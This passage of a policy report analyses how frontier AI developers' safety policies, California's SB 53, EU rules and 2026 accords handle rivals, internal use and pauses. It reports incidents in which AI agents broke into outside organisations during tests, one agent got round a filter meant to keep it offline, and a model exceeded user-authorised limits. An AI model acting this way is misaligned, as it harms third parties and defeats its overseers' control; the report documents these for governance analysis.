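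The old test remains in part of the definition of Critical, the highest threshold. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe even before release, for example because someone might steal the weights. It is also Critical if releasing it could uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the setting it has planned. Meta's model might therefore be rated High instead of Critical if a rival has an equally dangerous one. Meta would still have to reduce the risk before releasing the model, but would not have to meet the additional conditions on developing it.

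Comparisons with other models could also enter through Meta's experiments. When Meta decides which catastrophes to include, it asks whether they would be possible without general-purpose AI, which is a fixed baseline. But in its studies of how much a model helps people, the control group may use "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet. If volunteers completed 10% of a set of weapons-related tasks with the internet alone, 40% with existing AI models and 45% with Meta's new model, the new model would add 35 percentage points compared with the internet alone and 5 compared with existing models. Meta does not specify which figure would decide whether the model substantially contributes.

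Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is fair for the thresholds, which more models should now cross, and for the new section on loss of control. But the consequences of crossing a threshold look milder. According to the change log, the response to a Critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a High one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

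The difference may be smaller than these labels suggest. Version 1.1 already required Meta to stop only if it could not reduce the risk, and Meta still promises not to continue unless it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to the lowest of its three levels. Its promise to guard the weights of a Critical model is weaker, because it covers only what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company under pressure from competitors could judge many security measures commercially impracticable.

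### xAI and developers without a listed policy

Until this year, Elon Musk's company xAI had an exception for available information. Under its December 2025 policy, xAI (2025) could let its models answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was "already readily and easily available", including through an internet search. This is the most intuitive kind of marginal test, since refusing to repeat an encyclopaedia entry protects nobody. But in the same document xAI warned that AI could automate compiling knowledge and so help people overcome obstacles to building weapons. Facts that are each easy to find may be much more useful to an attacker once a model has selected and ordered them.

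The policy that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June does not include the exception. The company now promises to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it does not mention rivals' safeguards or the dangers that other models already pose.

xAI itself decides what is acceptable, which weakens what sounds like a unilateral commitment. The December version set some figures. For example, xAI would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June version contains no such figures. It lists market analysis and general trends among the information xAI may collect when it analyses a risk, so a competitor's release could still influence the result even though no clause allows for it.

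METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey from late 2025, lists Microsoft and Amazon among the twelve developers with published policies. Microsoft expects to revise its policy significantly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes processes designed to adopt best practice in evaluation and risk management as it matures. This should help Microsoft keep up with improvements elsewhere, but it makes part of the company's future standard depend on the rest of the industry.

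The twelve did not include Mistral or any Chinese developer, although Mistral and Zhipu AI had both agreed in Seoul to publish a policy by February 2025. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed a framework for each of five American and British developers but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). These companies may take precautions that they have not described, or may have published a policy since then. But rivals have little information for judging whether these companies meet the rivals' own standards.

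| Developer | Does it set a condition on rivals? | Does it compare risk with models already available? | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Not for the policy as a whole, but its security may match that of others | Yes, for misuse | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |
| Meta (April 2026) | No | In one definition of Critical, and possibly in its experiments | "uniquely enable"; for most purposes "substantially contribute" |
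| xAI (June 2026) | No | No | "determined to be acceptable" |
| Mistral | No policy listed in late 2025 | No policy listed | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No policy listed in late 2025 | No policy listed | None |

A policy that does not mention competitors is not necessarily safer. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers graded companies on their safety practices and gave the highest overall grade to Anthropic, which has the most elaborate conditions about competitors. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than most of the world. The grades cover much more than the wording of a policy, and the index appeared within weeks of xAI's new policy, so they may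 reflect little of that policy's content.

### How a marginal test can ratchet

If every developer measures its risk against what is already available, each release changes the starting point for the next. In the following example, five companies follow the same rule, which lets each release a model if it adds no more than 2 points to the existing risk. A point is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack. Attackers always use the most dangerous model they can get, and each new model is somewhat more capable than the last.

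| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Company B | 2 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Company C | 4 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| Company D | 6 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Company E | 8 points | 10 points | 2 points |

The risk has risen by 10 points without any company breaking its rule. If Company E had been first with the same model, its release would have added all 10 points at once, so E would have had to hold the model back, even though it is no safer when released last. Under an absolute limit of 4 points for any single model, the process would have stopped after Company B.

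The risk is also hard to lower again. If A withdraws its model, the risk stays the same, because attackers have four better ones. If E withdraws, the risk falls by only 2 points, and E loses its customers to D. All five would have to withdraw together to remove the 10 points, and even that won't work if any of the models is open-weight.

This happens only if the rule tolerates some increase and each model is more dangerous than the one before. If all five models were equally capable, the first would add 2 points and the rest would add almost nothing. But AI companies regularly overtake one another, and Google DeepMind accepts some increase without giving a figure. Its fixed baseline for thresholds does not prevent the ratchet. The baseline would show that all five models were dangerous, but the company could still compare them with one another when deciding how much protection each needed.

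An absolute limit on each company works well for misuse in this example because attackers need only one model, so the total risk depends on the worst one available. But the risk that a model escapes its developer's control adds up across companies. Five companies that each reach an absolute limit of 2 points together pose about 10. To keep the total at 4, somebody would have to divide the 4 points among the five companies, and no company can do that in its own policy.

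### The defence of marginal tests

The case for a marginal test is that withholding something people can already get protects nobody and burdens legitimate users. Google DeepMind also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the harm they prevent, to balance safety with innovation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several frontier developers founded, applies similar reasoning to which dangers safety policies should cover. It considers frontier safety policies especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". A company that also tried to guard against misuse that a search engine makes just as easy would have less time for the new dangers.

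The defence is strongest in cybersecurity, where a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or help the software's owner repair them first. If attackers already have such a model, withholding another may leave defenders worse off. Meta plans to study how a dangerous cyber ability would affect attackers and defenders, and to consider giving defenders access that others do not get. This could preserve much of the benefit without a general release.

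This reasoning justifies releasing a model that is no more dangerous than those already in circulation, but not the 2 extra points in the example, which come from abilities attackers did not have before. The argument is also weaker if the earlier model is available only through its developer's website, because that developer could still add safeguards or withdraw it. Those corrections are less useful if a second company has matched the first one's low standard. Once five companies have matched it, a government that wants to restore the old standard has to act against most of the industry instead of one careless developer.

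## National laws and voluntary accords in place of international rules

California and the European Union have made some of the practices in frontier safety policies compulsory without waiting for a treaty. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a compliance framework that explains how the company meets these laws, and kept their frontier safety policies as separate, voluntary documents. California can fine a company that violates its own compliance framework. But the promises that matter most when a company must decide whether to delay a dangerous model, including the clauses about rivals, are in the voluntary policies.

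### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before it offers a new frontier model to others, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be or require anyone to pause development.

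The EU's AI Act describes the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk and places duties on companies that provide them in Europe. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

Both laws draw heavily on the companies' own policies, which GovAI calls a foundation for frontier AI regulation around the world. Anthropic wanted California to make the practices in these policies compulsory. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) argued that without the law, developers might face growing incentives to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It would have preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

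### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's safety policy, on 28 May 2026 to comply with both laws. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the fuller safety document that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. It applies to models covered by either law, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on any legal threshold of computing power.

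| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
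| Models not yet released | Internal use "in some cases" | Safeguards during development for Critical models, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| A careless rival | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards on four conditions |

In practice, the compliance framework is closer to the Preparedness Framework than its much stricter wording on the size of harm suggests. OpenAI sorts models into tiers, and the second tier for biological weapons uses the same test as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, which is whether a model helps novices. A model that fell short of this test would stay in the lowest tier even if it slightly raised the chance of an attack that killed 60 people.

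A law can lead a developer to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its compliance framework covers harmful manipulation because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI has not yet defined any tiers for this risk. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

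The compliance framework is weaker on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its risk assessments apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent human oversight, but OpenAI does not explain which cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test rather than while working for a customer, so assessing only released products could miss such dangers.

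OpenAI also promises to review the compliance framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. This would make it harder to weaken the document unnoticed. But the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it could relax safeguards under the Preparedness Framework's clause about rivals if it judged the remaining risk acceptable under the compliance framework too.

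### Anthropic's compliance framework and internal use

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It did not name the EU's rules, and it said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

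Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than its Responsible Scaling Policy does. By July 2026, according to Anthropic, the framework included cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the policy. But only the policy has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's promises to delay a model when the company is ahead, or when its rivals are careful, depend on that threshold, so they are not part of the framework, which California can enforce.

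When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said SB 53 ensured that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and gave its reasons. SB 53 did not prevent this, because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, which thezvi reproduced. One was that the compliance framework is a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". The lack of such provisions matters because an AI system that helps build its successor can do much of that work before any customer sees the system.

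SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to send the state summaries of these assessments. Anthropic's framework covers sabotage by AI and loss of control, both of which can arise inside the company. If Calvin meant that Anthropic has no legal duties concerning internal use, he overstated his point.

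But a company can describe how it assesses a risk without promising to stop using a model that fails the assessment. Anthropic's public summaries of the framework mention no condition that would force it to stop. According to thezvi, Amodei replied that the company needed the framework to be flexible, which explains the lack of firm limits but does not dispute it. So Calvin seems right that the framework would not prevent Anthropic from using a dangerous model internally.

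A compliance framework could include a separate section on risk reports for internal use, as does the safety and security framework that METR (2025) posted online. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports already cover some internal models. Before a model's release, the voluntary policies at both Anthropic and OpenAI offer more protection than the compliance frameworks, but each company can change its policy without breaking the law.

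### One duty traced from the law to the company

A company document can depend heavily on the law behind it, as the duty to report incidents shows. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* gave the deadline in the bill as 15 days.

In its compliance framework, OpenAI turns this duty into a procedure. OpenAI may learn of a problem from staff, users, journalists or automated monitoring. Its staff judge how serious the problem is, contain it and look for the cause. They then check whether any law requires a report and, if so, send one to the "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". The framework does not set a deadline or name an authority, so both must come from the law.

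| What happens to SB 53 | What remains of the duty to report |
|---|---|
| California repeals it | OpenAI could still investigate incidents and would consider whether to tell anyone, but would owe California no report |
| California delays it | The same, until the new date |
| Congress overrides it with a federal reporting duty | OpenAI would report to a federal department instead, on that law's terms |
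| Congress overrides it without a replacement | The same as repeal |

EU law would still require OpenAI to report serious incidents involving models it offers in the EU. This gives the public some protection if one government changes its policy, although California would have to rely on the EU or OpenAI to pass on the information.

Congress may override state AI laws, a step known as federal pre-emption. A draft House bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would replace them with federal transparency and auditing duties, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that these would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should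 Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

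The two-page document asks each company that trains and releases frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
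4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. They committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) and accepted that it might later make sense to write them into law. The commitments are therefore unilateral, and none of the signatories reserved the right to drop its controls if a rival had weaker ones.

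But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, so six auditors could each reach a favourable conclusion by a different standard. None of the four steps requires a company to hold a model back while it fixes a problem. Five of the six signatories, all except Nvidia, had already promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The new accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee but does not repeat that promise.

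Little has happened in public since. As of early December, there is no known announcement that all six companies have hired an outside auditor. The accord would be more useful if the auditors published their findings, because developers could then judge whether a rival's precautions were as good as their own.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, and Anthropic confirmed this the same day. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers would also have to test their most powerful models and let independent evaluators assess them.

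The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

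The judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that other harms, such as fraud that uses AI, would not count.

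The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects comments from Calvin, who objected most strongly to a provision that he said seemed designed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend the development or use of a model. Only the federal government could then enforce a suspension, and it would face what he called an "absurdly high bar". Officials would have to show in detail that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. The court would have to consider the harm to the developer and would not have to defer to the officials' judgement. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than they are under existing law.

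Eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Calvin has read the provision correctly, a federal law containing it could make such an order unenforceable.

In a reply quoted in the same post, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state law, partly to make clear that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking a model because governments might abuse that power, but agreed that the standard should not be so high that nobody could use the power. He also pointed to two improvements that followed the summer's incidents.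 A court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. The reporting duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident did far too little damage for a court to suspend the model.

Cimino said the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, but the draft uses them to set when the government may intervene. A high threshold does less harm in a disclosure law because a company can assess a risk long before it becomes imminent. By the time officials can prove that more than 50 people are in imminent danger, they may have only days to act.

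Anthropic has reasons to distrust officials who can act without a judge. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. CNA reports that the draft would prohibit any other federal agency or officer from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers. It is unclear how both can be true.

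The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, thought the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law. For example, the framework mentions licensing evaluators, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the draft does not include government licensing. He feared that evaluators would compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

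Bullock judged the bill more favorably overall than Calvin did. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had proposed. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, but thought its government powers to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency were weaker.

Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including its work for SB 53, strict biological filters that drive away some scientists, and withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. According to thezvi's summary, he accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. His list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety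 before revenue, but it does not address the objection that the draft bill would make dangerous models harder to stop.

The draft may never become law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that a different bill, from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, was the only one with a chance of becoming law before 2027. Amodei has since set out principles for legislation that go further than the draft.

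### How far one jurisdiction's law reaches

A state or regional law can bind companies based elsewhere if they want to do business there. The leading American developers are based in California or have customers there, and the EU's rules apply to anyone who offers a covered model in Europe. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code and a US company responsible for complying with California's SB 53, so each regulator has a company it can hold to account.

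National laws have much less reach over a developer with no office, staff or assets in the jurisdiction. If a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, people in California can download it even if the company ignores SB 53. The EU could order the company to withdraw the model from the European market, but could not recall copies already downloaded. Neither California nor the EU could easily inspect what the company does in its laboratories. Export controls on chips reach further because they can slow foreign developers, but they do not make those developers take precautions.

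A national law can still be worthwhile for the companies it binds. In the earlier example of five developers, each company that delays loses 10 units but adds safety worth 4 units to each of the five.

| Developers that the law makes delay | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | −6 | +4 |
| Two | −2 | +8 |
| Three | +2 | +12 |
| Five | +10 | None left |

If a US law bound three of the five developers, each of the three would be better off, even though the other two contributed nothing. The companies therefore need the law to cover enough frontier developers, but they do not need every country to join. The two developers outside the law would benefit even more, so they would have little reason to join later. The calculation also fails if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. No law described here requires a delay, so the companies'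 willingness to accept one that does is still untested.

National law also appeals to developers because it can arrive sooner than a treaty and because a company with good lobbyists can help write it. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. A single federal law would also spare companies from following different rules in each state, which OpenAI seems to value highly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which critiques OpenAI's federal proposal, found that the company had specified how federal law would override state law far more fully than how anyone would measure risks or choose assessors. The two companies do not always want the same rules, however. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts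 bill that OpenAI objected to.

Federal law could also make an international arrangement easier to establish. The channel between Washington and Beijing will work only if each government hears about serious incidents from its own companies. SB 53 requires companies to report these incidents to a state emergency office, whereas Anthropic's draft would have them report to a federal department, which could more easily pass on a warning. This is a good reason to create a federal reporting duty, but Congress could do so without overriding the state ones.

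A company that settles for national law gives up evidence about its foreign rivals. Anthropic could learn from American audits whether OpenAI and Google protect their models well enough, but it would learn nothing about a developer in China. Even under the strictest American law, Anthropic could still be released from its duty to match careful competitors if a single Chinese developer had a highly capable model and its precautions were unknown.

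## Pauses and delays in 2026 that no outside rule required

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training or withheld a model several times in 2026, although no law or treaty required it. Most of these steps followed incidents in which a company's own agents had accessed systems they should not have. Anthropic's steps in November were precautions, and they came closest to a unilateral pause, which the company had argued could leave the world less safe.

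| When | Company | What it held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | Anthropic released them |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Work could resume once it complied |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Training resumed, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
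| Several weeks, announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Anthropic resumed the training |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No announced end, but probably over in part by mid-November |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
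| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Due to start in January 2027, or later |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still in force in early December |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

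OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical when it paused work, so its Preparedness Framework did not yet require a halt. The pause was narrower than a halt because work that met the new requirements could continue.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended to get its latest models ready for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Reinforcement learning carries its own risk because agents often use tools while they learn. A model can do little damage during pretraining, the first stage, because it only learns to predict text. But an agent that practises tasks on a computer may break into a system long before its developer decides whether to release the agent.

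OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after the largest run restarted. It is unclear how much the August pauses delayed that release, if at all, because the training OpenAI paused may have been for later models.

The September pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a model after training, so the pause also affected models that OpenAI had already finished. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After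 Agents Probed Government Sites...*, instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts may be right, because the September escape would have worried OpenAI more after the summer's incidents.

The announcement left some doubt about how much OpenAI had stopped. If "with tool-use" applied only to inference, the company had halted all training of its most capable models. If the phrase also applied to training, pretraining could have continued, since it doesn't require tools.

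OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It does not appear to have announced an end to the pause, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to a headline listed beside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have tested and sold a new flagship model without letting it use tools, so it had probably lifted at least part of the pause within eight weeks. By 18 November it had introduced compulsory safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. These may be some of the safeguards it was waiting for, though it has not publicly connected the two.

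OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised it to do. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of the same model, the decision delayed the release by about two to seven weeks. If it is a different model, OpenAI may have discarded much of its work on GPT-6.1 Astra.

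### Anthropic's earlier pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, it said it had stopped some training for several weeks in response. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

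The pause covered the riskier of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Anthropic also halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Halting the evaluations had drawbacks for safety as well as for business, because they help a developer find out how dangerous a model is. But the break-ins had happened during tests of this kind.

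Karnofsky objected to promising a pause because a company would often lack evidence to convince others of the danger. In the summer of 2026 both companies had that evidence, since outsiders had already suffered the break-ins. Each company also stopped only the activities that seemed most likely to cause another break-in, which is much easier to defend to staff and investors than an open-ended halt.

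Anthropic's longest delay came before these incidents. According to a timeline in The Next Web, in the first six months of 2026 the company withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway. Amodei later wrote on X, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A developer can still use a model it withholds from customers, so Anthropic may have lost more in sales than in research.

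### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. METR was then examining the speed of Anthropic's own research, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November it published its central estimate, that the rate of progress had doubled. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, employee numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

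The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later improvement look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them with competitors' models would hide some of Anthropic's progress.

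METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in a document that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Before METR's report, as thezvi notes, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate.

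METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed, but was very unsure, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original rate. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that models working entirely on their own would soon contribute more.

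Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and a programmer who finishes a task in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait days for an experiment.

The estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at the messier parts of research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. But progress may speed up further as Anthropic automates more of its research. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further improvement in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding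 of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report expressed less certainty than the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's policy set its threshold at a factor of two, so readers of the public version had less warning of how close the company was to it.

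### The part of the policy that Anthropic activated

According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The newspaper was most likely referring to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic told investors on 10 November it had met.

Anthropic has met the threshold, so it must carry out its plans for automated research and justify going ahead in a Risk Report, whatever its competitors do. It may also have to commission an outside review if it redacts that report as heavily as it redacted METR's study.

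Appendix A's promises about competitors probably did not require a delay, because Anthropic could not easily show that it had a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies were "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A rival that close might soon have a highly capable model of its own.

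It also could not easily show that every relevant competitor was taking strong precautions, which would have made a delay compulsory too. OpenAI had just shelved a model that went beyond its instructions, and Chinese developers had disclosed little about their safeguards.

The order of events also suggests that the threshold did not cause the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, about two weeks before it told investors that it had met the threshold. The timing is not conclusive, because Appendix A also covers highly capable models that Anthropic expects to develop imminently. But Amodei presented the company's November measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wanted, not as duties under its policy.

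PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original promise to pause, which might have made the November delay compulsory. The delay was close to what that promise had demanded, but nobody could have required Anthropic to make it.

### What Anthropic delayed and what it continued

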